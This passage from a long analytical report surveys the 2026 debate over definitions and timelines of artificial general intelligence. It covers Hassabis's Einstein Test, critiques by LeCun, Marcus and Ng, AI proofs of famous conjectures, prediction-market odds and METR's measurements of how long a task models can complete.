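| All the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Hassabis | No, if Google DeepMind is right about current systems |

Astra therefore meets Huang's definition but not Hassabis's. The evidence that it fails Hassabis's is limited, because it is a competitor's general judgement rather than a test of Astra. Two weeks after Astra's release, the DeepMind Institute, which Hassabis, Legg and James Manyika of Google direct, said in its launch essay that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks. It added that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

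High scores on standard benchmarks are unlikely to change Hassabis's mind. According to 程, he sees the industry's race to raise them as optimisation for narrow tasks. This view has some merit, because laboratories do train towards the tests that customers look at. But if no benchmark could ever satisfy his definition of AGI, he could go on saying "not yet" indefinitely, so he needs to say what would satisfy him.

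### The Einstein Test

His answer, proposed in February 2026, is the Einstein Test. In the version 程 describes, the developer trains an AI only on what people knew before 1901. To pass, the AI must then work out, without outside hints, what Einstein published in 1905: special relativity, the explanation of the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the account of Brownian motion (the jiggling of tiny particles in a fluid) and the equation E = mc².

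The test is appealing because the AI can't have seen the answer in training. This also rules out existing commercial models, since Astra and Gemini were both trained on a great deal of text about Einstein. Someone would have to train a new model from scratch, and a pass would be better evidence for the training method than for any product on sale.

Building the training set would be difficult. Far less text survives from before 1901 than today's models are trained on, so a model might fail for lack of data. Old books also come in later editions with modern prefaces and footnotes, and library catalogues get dates wrong. A few stray pages on relativity could spoil the result, and the developers would have trouble proving there were none. Researchers at the University of Zurich have shown that language models can be trained only on text from before a fixed date, but their earliest cut-off is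 1913, which is too late for this purpose.

An AI with a 1901 cut-off would have to explain the photoelectric effect with less evidence than Einstein had. Einstein relied on Philipp Lenard's 1902 finding that brighter light doesn't give the ejected electrons more energy, which the AI wouldn't have. The cut-off narrowly includes Max Planck's idea that energy comes in packets, which he introduced in December 1900.

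Someone also has to decide what to ask the AI. Asking it to reconcile the laws of electricity and magnetism with the relativity of motion would already be a large hint, because much of Einstein's achievement was seeing that this was the problem. Hassabis's remarks at Davos suggest that he would want the AI to find the problem unaided. But an AI working unaided might produce ten thousand theories, one of them correct, and an examiner who knows modern physics would pick that one out. A fair test would need to limit the number of attempts and make the AI choose its own best theory.

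Judges would also have to decide what counts as the same result as Einstein's. By the middle of 1905, Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had most of the equations of special relativity but still believed in an ether, the medium thought to carry light. An AI that reached their theory would make the right predictions but miss Einstein's idea that the ether was unnecessary.

None of the accounts of the test mentions anyone running it. A pass would be extraordinary evidence of original thought, but a failure would be much less informative, since almost every physicist alive in 1901 also failed it despite having general intelligence. Hassabis can reply that Einstein had a human mind, so whatever he did is within the full range of human abilities. That is consistent, but it makes the standard the best that any human has ever done, which is much higher than most people imagine when they hear "human-level".

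### DeepMind's levels and Legg's reply

*Levels of AGI*, a framework published in 2023 by Google DeepMind researchers including Legg, offers a more practical measure. It rates a system separately on how well it performs and on how wide a range of tasks it covers. The performance levels are "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person), "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult), "expert" (the top 10%), "virtuoso" (the top 1%) and "superhuman". The tasks are mental ones, so a system doesn't need a body.

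On the two scales, Huang's car would rank high on performance but be classed as narrow, like AlphaFold. In 2023 the researchers classed ChatGPT as emerging AGI and found no general system that had reached "competent", the level they thought closest to what people usually mean by AGI. However, the framework has no agreed list of tasks, and Brockman and his critics would argue over which tasks to include.

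Legg answered Brockman and Huang in September. Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, who was one of the first people to use the term, told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI achieved. 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) gives the fuller account of the interview. Legg acknowledged that companies define AGI differently, but said it wasn't clear that Astra met even OpenAI's own standard, and in his opinion it did not. He took that standard to cover most economically valuable *cognitive* work. His verdict is harsher because this is easier for a program to meet than the charter's wording.

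Legg also has an interest here, because agreeing with Brockman would have meant conceding that a competitor reached AGI first. But his objection doesn't depend on Google's definition, and Brockman didn't answer it in his remarks at the launch.

Legg also repeated an old forecast, a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. By "minimal" he means a system that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do, rather than one that matches the rarest human achievements. Hassabis, his co-founder, defines AGI by that higher standard, yet a month later he said it was two to three years away, which makes his forecast seem bolder. Either he is considerably more optimistic than Legg, or he wasn't applying the Einstein Test when he spoke to the Journal.

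### How much of the dispute is about the word

Huang and Hassabis disagree about whether AGI exists almost entirely because they use the term differently. Huang's remark that AI agents couldn't build Nvidia suggests that he sees some of the same gaps in today's AI as Hassabis does.

Brockman and Legg's disagreement is at least partly factual, because Legg accepts OpenAI's standard for the sake of argument and still says Astra doesn't meet it. Someone could settle the factual question by giving a representative sample of paid work to Astra and to people who do it for a living, then comparing the results, including the errors. OpenAI's launch demonstrations fall well short of that, so Legg has the stronger case about what had been shown by September. That may soon change if models keep improving as fast as they did between GPT-5.6 and Astra.

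The disagreement between Amodei and Hassabis is the most substantial, since both have demanding definitions. They differ over whether faster programming and AI research will lead to AI that can do the rest of human thinking, or whether something is missing that more speed won't provide. Even AI proofs of famous conjectures don't quite settle this, because people had posed the conjectures. But the gap between their dates is small, and it falls within the few years of leeway that Amodei allows in his own forecast.

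## Those who expect AGI later or doubt the forecast

People who doubt that AGI is two to three years away give different reasons, and few offer their own date. Yann LeCun thinks the industry's main method is a dead end, and Gary Marcus thinks today's systems are too unreliable. Andrew Ng doubts that existing tests could detect AGI if it arrived. Other critics point to the money AI companies make from short forecasts, or to the many predictions that have already failed. Most of these people spoke before Hassabis's October interview, and no published account reports a reply from any of them.

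### LeCun and Marcus on current methods

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. He later left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to start AMI Labs, which builds what he calls "world models". *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) covers the July talk in which he explained the move.

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text. LeCun objects that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. Hardly anyone writes down that a cup falls when pushed off a table, but a toddler learns this by watching and trying. A world model would learn to predict how a scene will change, including after a particular action. A machine could use these predictions to compare plans before carrying one out.

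Since 2023 LeCun has also made a mathematical argument. He assumes that each word a model writes has a small chance, *e*, of sending the answer off course, and that the model never recovers. The chance that an answer of *n* words stays on course is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, that chance is about 37% after 1,000 words and less than 0.01% after 10,000.

In October, 程 summarised LeCun's best case, in which researchers might hope to show within five years that they are on the right track, but did not say when LeCun gave this view. That best case would put AGI in the 2030s at the earliest, so LeCun contradicts Hassabis on timing more clearly than the other critics do.

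Hassabis rejects the idea that today's main techniques are a dead end. In Y Combinator's April 2026 interview *Demis Hassabis*, he said he was "pretty sure" they would be part of the final AGI design. He also mentioned Genie, a world model that Google builds on top of Gemini. So he and LeCun agree that AI needs to understand the physical world, but disagree about whether engineers can add that understanding to existing models or must start again.

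Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, bases his case on what AI systems get wrong. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) wrote in September that there are "a zillion things smart people can (usually) do that machines still struggle with". His first example was not making things up, and he also mentioned work that only exceptional people can do, such as writing a prize-winning novel. This objection to a forecast of AGI in Hassabis's sense is fair, because a system that occasionally invents facts with complete confidence needs constant supervision, however capable it is otherwise.

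Marcus and Hassabis may not disagree about the date, though. Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü* reports that Marcus told a conference in Dubai in December that AGI would not arrive in 2027, and Hassabis's range starts in October 2028.

### What Hassabis says is missing

Hassabis told Y Combinator that AGI would need continual learning, long-term reasoning, better memory and more consistency, and that these were "still unsolved". He thought gradually improving existing techniques might be enough, but put the odds at about 50-50 that "one or two big ideas" were still missing.

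Those odds are hard to reconcile with a confident forecast of two to three years, because nobody can predict when a big idea will come. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by October 2029 if nothing big is missing and a 20% chance if something is. With those odds, the overall chance is 50%. For a much higher estimate, Hassabis would have to believe either that the missing ideas will come quickly or that recent work has made it less likely that any are missing. He may believe both, but the accounts of his October interview don't quote him on either point.

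**Continual learning** means learning from experience after training has finished. A language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights, which normally stay fixed while people use it. A new employee remembers on Friday what a colleague explained on Monday, while an AI agent can save notes about Monday and reread them, but its weights stay the same. Updating the weights is risky because the same weights hold many pieces of knowledge, so training on new material can damage old abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

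The brain manages this much better. Hassabis studied the hippocampus, which helps the brain fit new memories in among old ones, partly by replaying important episodes during sleep. DeepMind borrowed the idea in 2013 for a program that learned Atari games by replaying its past moves. Hassabis agreed with his interviewer that engineers were still using "duct tape" for today's large models. In January, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026) had quoted him as saying that the problem "has not been cracked yet".

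Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), is more optimistic. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview published by the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm named continual backprop. Sutton and colleagues published the algorithm in *Nature* in 2024. It keeps resetting a few little-used parts of a network so that the network can go on learning. Their experiments used networks far smaller than a frontier model, and mainly studied how networks lose the ability to learn new things rather than how they forget old ones. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, that aims to build a very large system that never stops learning.

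**Long-term memory** is a related problem. A model can work only with the text, images and sound in its context window, which Hassabis compares to human working memory. People can hold about seven digits in mind, while a model can hold a million or more tokens (short pieces of text or other data). But a million tokens cover only about twenty minutes of live video, he said, so an assistant meant to understand a month of someone's life needs a different method. In the current method, which Hassabis called "pretty brute force", engineers put everything into the window, including unimportant or wrong information, and the model has to find what matters for the decision at hand.

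Better engineering has already helped a good deal. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the testers' standard set-up and 99.9% when a special adapter let it keep its earlier reasoning from one request to the next. Remembering what it has already tried is a great advantage because the model has to work out each puzzle's rules for itself. Still, remembering one puzzle from start to finish is much easier than remembering a client for a year.

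**Consistent reasoning** means not failing at easy things while succeeding at hard ones. In Hassabis's chess example, as Summify summarises it, a model may recognise that a move is a blunder, fail to find a better one and play it anyway. Consistency matters most in long tasks, where one silly mistake can spoil hours of work.

Astra's scores were still very uneven in September. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴绛枫, 2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 72.6% on a test of operating a computer. It scored 59.3% on complex professional tasks and only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles ordinary office processes. The length of tasks that models can handle is growing quickly, but the evaluator METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is for tasks that a model completes only half the time.

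By late 2026, public evidence showed rapid progress on long reasoning and useful workarounds for memory limits, but no one had publicly demonstrated a solution to continual learning in a frontier model.

### What the autumn's proofs show about originality

A common version of the first objection, that AI can only recombine what people have already written, became very hard to defend in autumn 2026.

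On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Computers can quickly find fairly good answers to many optimisation problems, such as dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The conjecture implies that for many such problems, even slightly improving on the standard guarantees is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to exist. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction. The same day, OpenAI published a way to multiply very large numbers in slightly fewer steps than most experts had believed possible, as the mathematician David Harvey explained in a note on the algorithm.

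Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge guided the approach, but he says in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the company's AI, Claude, "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day.

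Three days later Anthropic, followed by OpenAI, released AI proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas are the same except that the determinant has some minus signs where the permanent has only plus signs. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, but the proofs show that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications can produce the permanent, as Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

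The models could not have copied these results, because nobody had found them before. Besides filling in steps, finding a long proof requires guessing which intermediate claims are worth proving, which is a modest form of asking new questions. The Riemann proof also weakens LeCun's calculation about accumulating errors. His formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but a model working with a proof checker can find the mistake, go back and try again.

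Marcus could reasonably see this as some support for his long-held view that neural networks need help from systems that follow strict logical rules, such as Lean. When he made a bet about AI at the end of 2024, one of his ten challenges was to turn ordinary written proofs into a form that a computer can verify. The autumn's results suggest that AI is at least close to meeting that challenge.

The proofs are weaker evidence that AI has become general. As Hassabis noted at Davos, a machine can check mathematics but not a business strategy, a friendship or a novel. Even within mathematics, success was patchy. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and that the manuscripts it posted on 6 October solved or made progress on 372 of them, about 9%. That is a remarkable number of open problems, but OpenAI published no progress on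 the rest.

In April, Hassabis distinguished between finding a new move in Go and inventing the game. His program AlphaGo surprised experts in 2016 with move 37, a brilliant and unfamiliar move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. He now wants a system that could invent Go, given only a description of a beautiful game with rules that take five minutes to learn and enough depth for many lifetimes. The autumn's proofs were far harder than move 37, but people still chose the problems and knew what would count as success. Hassabis admitted that existing models may not lack anything needed for this kind of invention, and that a sufficiently creative person might already be able to get such work out of them.

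None of this refutes LeCun's main objection, which was always about the physical world, because a system can prove theorems without knowing how cups fall.

### Ng on benchmarks

Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain and of the online-course company Coursera, doesn't claim to know when AGI will come. 程 paraphrases him as saying that benchmarks certainly won't reveal whether it has arrived. Ng explained why in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (January 2026), where he also called AGI a term of hype. He argued that because a benchmark's questions are fixed, developers end up tuning their models to them, directly or indirectly, and that any fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence.

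He proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" instead. A judge designs several days of work that a person could do remotely on a computer, and the AI has to do it as well as a skilled professional. The judge might train the AI to answer customers' calls, listen to the calls and then give feedback. This would test continual learning in a way most benchmarks don't, because the AI has to improve after being corrected. The test would be slow and expensive. Judges would also need to repeat it across many kinds of work, since success in a call centre wouldn't prove general ability.

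Others share Ng's doubts. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, says that "benchmark success per se does not entail general intelligence". ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, also said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, as 吴绛枫 reports. Its benchmark comes from François Chollet, who thinks intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system learns new skills rather than by what it already knows (Fortune, 2026). That makes it a better test of generality than an exam, but Astra's two scores show how much results depend on the set-up. The lower score is closer to the ability of the model alone, and the higher one to that of a system built around it. The 98.6% reported at Astra's launch is close to the higher score, so comparing it fairly with another company's result requires knowing how that model was tested.

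Ng is right that no benchmark can certify AGI, though a test can still rule it out. If a system repeatedly fails at something that most people find easy, it lacks one of the abilities in Hassabis's definition, however well it does elsewhere. Astra's 41.4% on office processes is therefore better evidence against Brockman's claim that AGI has arrived than its 99.9% is evidence for it. We can't infer much about 2029 from either score. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose so much between GPT-5.6 and Astra that the sceptics can't use today's failures to show that AGI is far away.

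### Who gains from a short forecast

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender make a more political objection. They call AGI "a vague signifier for a technology that will somehow lead to endless abundance" and argue that company leaders define it in whatever way suits their finances. Promising AGI, they argue, helps these leaders attract private investment and public money while avoiding accountability. The essay opens with the investor Masayoshi Son, who said at the White House launch of Stargate, a huge programme of AI data centres, that AGI was coming "very, very soon".

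吴绛枫 made a similar point about the September announcements, arguing that Huang's mention of Nvidia's processors in his post implied that buying more of them leads to more intelligence, a message that serves Nvidia's interest in selling them.

This is a good reason not to take a forecast on trust, and it applies to Hassabis, whose employer sells AI. But it isn't evidence that the forecast is wrong. The people with most to gain also see unreleased models and internal results, so they may be both biased and better informed than their critics. Outsiders can give more weight to evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker's honesty, such as a proof anyone can check or a test that another organisation runs.

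Some evidence also suggests that the short forecasts are sincere. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, shortly before the company sold shares to the public. 凤凰网 reports that Coxon said people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this is not a marketing trick. According to Coxon, many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press and express more fear in private. If so, commercial pressure may be making some public statements calmer than the speakers' real opinions.

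Sceptics can have financial interests too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that LeCun warned in June of a "big bubble explosion" at the AI laboratories while raising a billion dollars for his own company. Investors are more likely to fund an alternative to language models if they think language models are failing. This financial interest doesn't make LeCun wrong, and the same is true of Hassabis and Google's interests.

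### Predictions that failed

AI researchers have been making confident forecasts for about seventy years. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, 39 years after the chess prediction, and machines still can't do every kind of human work.

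Recent forecasters have made the same mistake over shorter periods. Musk's 2024 forecast for 2025 is one example. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars both times and got no answer. Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months was too early for the industry as a whole.

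Hinton also got a well-known forecast wrong when he predicted in 2016 that AI would read all medical scans within five years. He now says he was wrong "by a factor of two or so, maybe even a factor of three", according to Stellar Moments, a site that summarises interviews. An error of that size would turn Hassabis's two to three years into four to nine, which would put AGI between 2030 and 2035.

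This record justifies some caution about dates, but it can't show that AGI is far off. If AGI arrives in 2029, every prediction of an earlier year will still have been wrong, so people should expect a long list of failures by 2026 whether or not AGI is near. Many of the old predictions also came true eventually. Simon and Newell correctly predicted that computers would prove important theorems, but they badly underestimated how long it would take because they didn't know which problems they still had to solve. Hassabis could be making the same mistake with his "one or two big ideas". However, by the writer Benjamin Todd's count, most forecasters since early 2025 have underestimated progress. Hassabis's own AGI forecasts can't be checked yet, since even the earliest date in his recent ranges is still in the future.

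### Where Hinton stands

Hinton isn't a sceptic about AGI, though he sometimes appears in lists of people with longer forecasts. 程 reports that in an interview on 24 September 2026, Hinton still thought *superintelligence* might take another five to ten years (2031 to 2036). Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI, so on his view AGI should arrive by then and could come several years earlier. His forecast is compatible with Hassabis's but doesn't confirm it.

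His other statements that autumn were more urgent. On 9 September he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity seemed a reasonable guess, though nobody knew how to calculate it. 凤凰网 quotes him as saying he used to think such a catastrophe was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that he told journalists after a briefing for senators that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. Later that month he joined Bengio and scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI builds better AI (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*).

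In mid-October, days before Hassabis's interview appeared, Hinton responded to an attack by Huang on his past predictions. Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*, reports that Hinton also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. A month later, Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, covered a lecture series named after Hinton, under a headline about a "three-year alarm bell". Hinton appeared there with the safety researcher Paul Christiano, and the headline doesn't attribute the three years to either man, so it shouldn't be treated as a new forecast by Hinton.

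Yann LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026). He and Geoffrey Hinton disagree about both the danger and the potential of current AI methods. Hinton thinks these methods could lead to something smarter than people within a decade, while LeCun thinks they are a dead end.

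## What forecasters and prediction markets expect

Late in 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in April 2030, about six months after the end of Hassabis's range. Several prominent forecasters brought their dates forward that November, some to 2027, and cited new evidence about the speed of research inside Anthropic. The figures with known dates are too far apart in time to show whether Hassabis's interview changed any of these forecasts.

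### How the platforms work

Metaculus users do not bet money. They forecast when AGI will arrive by drawing a curve that spreads the probability over many possible dates, and they can redraw it at any time. The site combines the curves and publishes the median, the date by which users collectively think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Users earn points for accuracy once the answer is known. That is a good incentive for a question about next month's election, but the AGI question can stay open until 2200, so a careless forecaster may not lose any points for a very long time.

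In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if something happens. Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* pays a dollar per "Yes" share if the announcement comes in time and nothing if it doesn't. At 14 cents, it makes sense to buy only for someone who thinks the chance is above 14%, and to sell only for someone who thinks it is lower, so the price settles near the traders' overall estimate. Kalshi also uses real money, while Manifold uses a play currency. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that these markets were a niche pastime until recently but grew into a business worth billions of dollars in 2026.

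Market prices are a rougher guide to events that are years away. If a trader can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a guaranteed dollar in four years is worth about 85 cents today, so long-dated contracts can trade below their true odds unless the exchange pays interest. Few traders may bother to correct a wrong price if they have to wait until 2030 to profit.

Some of the traders are now AI programs. Alexander met a start-up founder who said his program had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament in which ten professional Metaculus forecasters beat the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

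### The AGI questions and their rules

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* has drawn about 1,900 forecasters since Anthony, its author, opened it in January 2020. Its resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding when the event has happened, require a single software system to pass four tests:

- It must reliably pass a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test, in which judges can send text, images and audio and try to expose it as a machine.
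- It must put together a detailed scale model of a Ferrari racing car from the instructions, using robotic hands.
- On a broad exam covering dozens of academic subjects, it must score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average.
- It must solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

The system must also be integrated enough to explain what it is doing, so a developer can't pass by bundling four separate programs together.

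The best models of 2026 would very probably pass the exam and the programming test, which leaves the Turing test and the car. Hassabis's definition covers only cognitive abilities, so a system could meet it and still fail on Metaculus because its robot mishandled a small part. A system could also pass all four Metaculus tests without having an original idea in physics. The very few traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance at 76% that the first system to pass won't deserve the name AGI in the view of the person who set the question.

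Metaculus (2023) also has an easier question about "weakly general" AI, with tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass. "The Metaculus date" for AGI is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies the question.

The contracts on Kalshi depend on company announcements. One contract, shown on the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare's page *When will any company achieve AGI?*, requires a company to officially announce that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" don't count. A second contract, shown on Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, pays out if OpenAI says it has attained AGI, with OpenAI as the source for verifying the outcome.

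| Question | What has to happen | Date of the figure | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Four tests passed | Late October 2025 | Median June 2033 |
| Metaculus | Same | 15 March 2026 | Median September 2032 |
| Metaculus | Same | 10 November 2026 or later | Median 15 April 2030 |
| Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question | Same | April 2026 | Average May 2036 |
| Kalshi, any company | Official announcement | June 2026 | 64% before 2029; 71% before 2030; 73% before 2031 |
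| OpenAI only, apparently Kalshi | Announcement by OpenAI | April 2026 | 15% before 2027; 26% before 2028; 44% before 2030 |
| Polymarket, OpenAI only | Announcement by OpenAI | Undated | 14% before 2027 |

The March figure comes from a stored copy of the Metaculus page on Longterm Wiki. The median moved 29 months earlier between March and November. In the same period, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AI proved several famous conjectures, and METR published its findings about Anthropic. Each of these gave forecasters more evidence than one well-informed person's opinion. Isolating the effect of Hassabis's interview would require readings from just before and just after 20 October. The dated market prices don't help either, since they come from the spring and early summer.

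Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the same rules as Metaculus, but its April date was more than three years later than Metaculus's March date. Much of the gap probably arises because Manifold displays an average and Metaculus a median. If traders assign a small chance to AGI taking until the 2080s, that makes the average years later but barely changes the median.

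A high price on an announcement contract may reflect traders' beliefs about marketing as much as their beliefs about technology. For example, when Greg Brockman spoke at the launch of Astra, traders in these contracts would have cared a great deal whether he was speaking for himself or for OpenAI, but his remarks should have made no difference to forecasts on Metaculus. A company could also build AGI without announcing it, because it fears regulators or uses a stricter definition.

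The Kalshi prices also imply that if no company has announced AGI by the start of 2029, an announcement is less likely in 2030 than in 2029. In June, traders gave a 36% chance that no company would announce AGI before 2029, and a 7% chance that the first announcement would come that year. If none had come by the start of 2029, the chance of one that year would therefore be about 19%. The same calculation for 2030 gives 7%. It would be strange to expect AGI to become less likely each year while AI keeps improving. Perhaps traders think that any company willing to claim AGI would have done so by then, or perhaps hardly anyone trades the later dates.

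### An illustration of what the dates imply

A median and a range of years are hard to compare until both are converted to probabilities over the same period. The following figures are illustrative, not anyone's published forecast.

Suppose "two to three years" means a 50% chance of AGI within three years, and that the chance is the same each year. If the yearly chance is *p*, the probability of no AGI after three years is (1 − *p*)³. Setting this equal to one half gives a *p* of about 21%. For a forecaster whose median is 13 years away, the same method gives about 5% a year and about 15% within three years.

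A person who expects AGI around 2040 may still see roughly a one-in-seven chance of it by late 2029. The two forecasters' medians are a decade apart, but both think AGI could plausibly arrive within three years. The method gives about a 45% chance by October 2029 when applied to Metaculus's November estimate, close to the even odds assumed for Hassabis.

Assuming a constant chance each year is too simple, though. At 21% a year, the probability of AGI within two years is 37%, and only 13% falls in the third year, the one Hassabis named. If he meant his range literally, he must think the chance is small now and will rise steeply in 2028.

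### How earlier forecasts turned out

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

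Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a panel on which AI experts and superforecasters answer the same questions as members of the public. Todd joined it in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026. That was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by September. Most panellists expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did in April.

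AI researchers were just as surprised. In December 2024, more than a thousand researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey about when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, about 28 years early.

Most of the forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's scoring therefore gives good reason to distrust forecasts of slow gains in test scores, but less reason to distrust forecasts that AI will affect society slowly. It can't settle when AGI will arrive, because none of the forecast dates for AGI has passed yet.

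Experts' answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers gave even odds that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked instead about every *occupation*, they gave even odds by 2116. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so a gap of nearly 70 years suggests that many respondents had no settled view on either date. Their answers are also three years old and predate most of the progress that Todd describes.

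*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, has held up better than most forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026 by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted speed. They raised that figure to about 75% when more data came in. But the scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. According to Todd, it had the largest one earning at a rate of $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

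### Extending the trend in task length

Many of the shortest AGI timelines draw on measurements by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to each model. They fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Task length is measured in human working time, and the AI itself may finish a ten-hour task in twenty minutes.

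*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that AI models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizons of the best public models had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

If that pace continues, the horizon will reach about 2,300 hours, or a little over a year of full-time human work, in October 2028, when Hassabis's range begins. By October 2029 it will reach about 23,000 hours, or eleven years of work. A modest slowdown, to a doubling every six months, would reduce the October 2028 figure to about 385 hours, or less than ten weeks of work.

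METR's measurements are good enough to support its estimate of the doubling time, but its estimates of the time horizons are less certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That error matters less than it seems to, because at the current pace horizons grow by that much in about four months. It would be a more serious problem if METR used better human testers on the harder tasks, because that could distort the doubling time too.

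Extending the line also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them half an hour, so models needed only a small gain in ability to get from one to the other. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of task length. This weakens arguments based on the early part of the trend, but all the recent growth has been beyond the half-hour mark.

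There is also no agreed time horizon that would count as AGI. *AI 2027* used the trend to forecast an "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading company would sooner lay off its human programmers than stop using it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April Daniel Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, at 80% reliability, because a new Claude model had impressed him. By August, Kokotajlo and his colleagues were looking for other methods. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says it is unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to full automation of coding.

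### What the task measurements leave out

A computer can check the answers to METR's main tasks, and developers can train models intensively on such work. But it can take months to learn whether a research question was a good choice, so METR also tried some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results bear on Hassabis's forecast because his definition of AGI includes original thinking.

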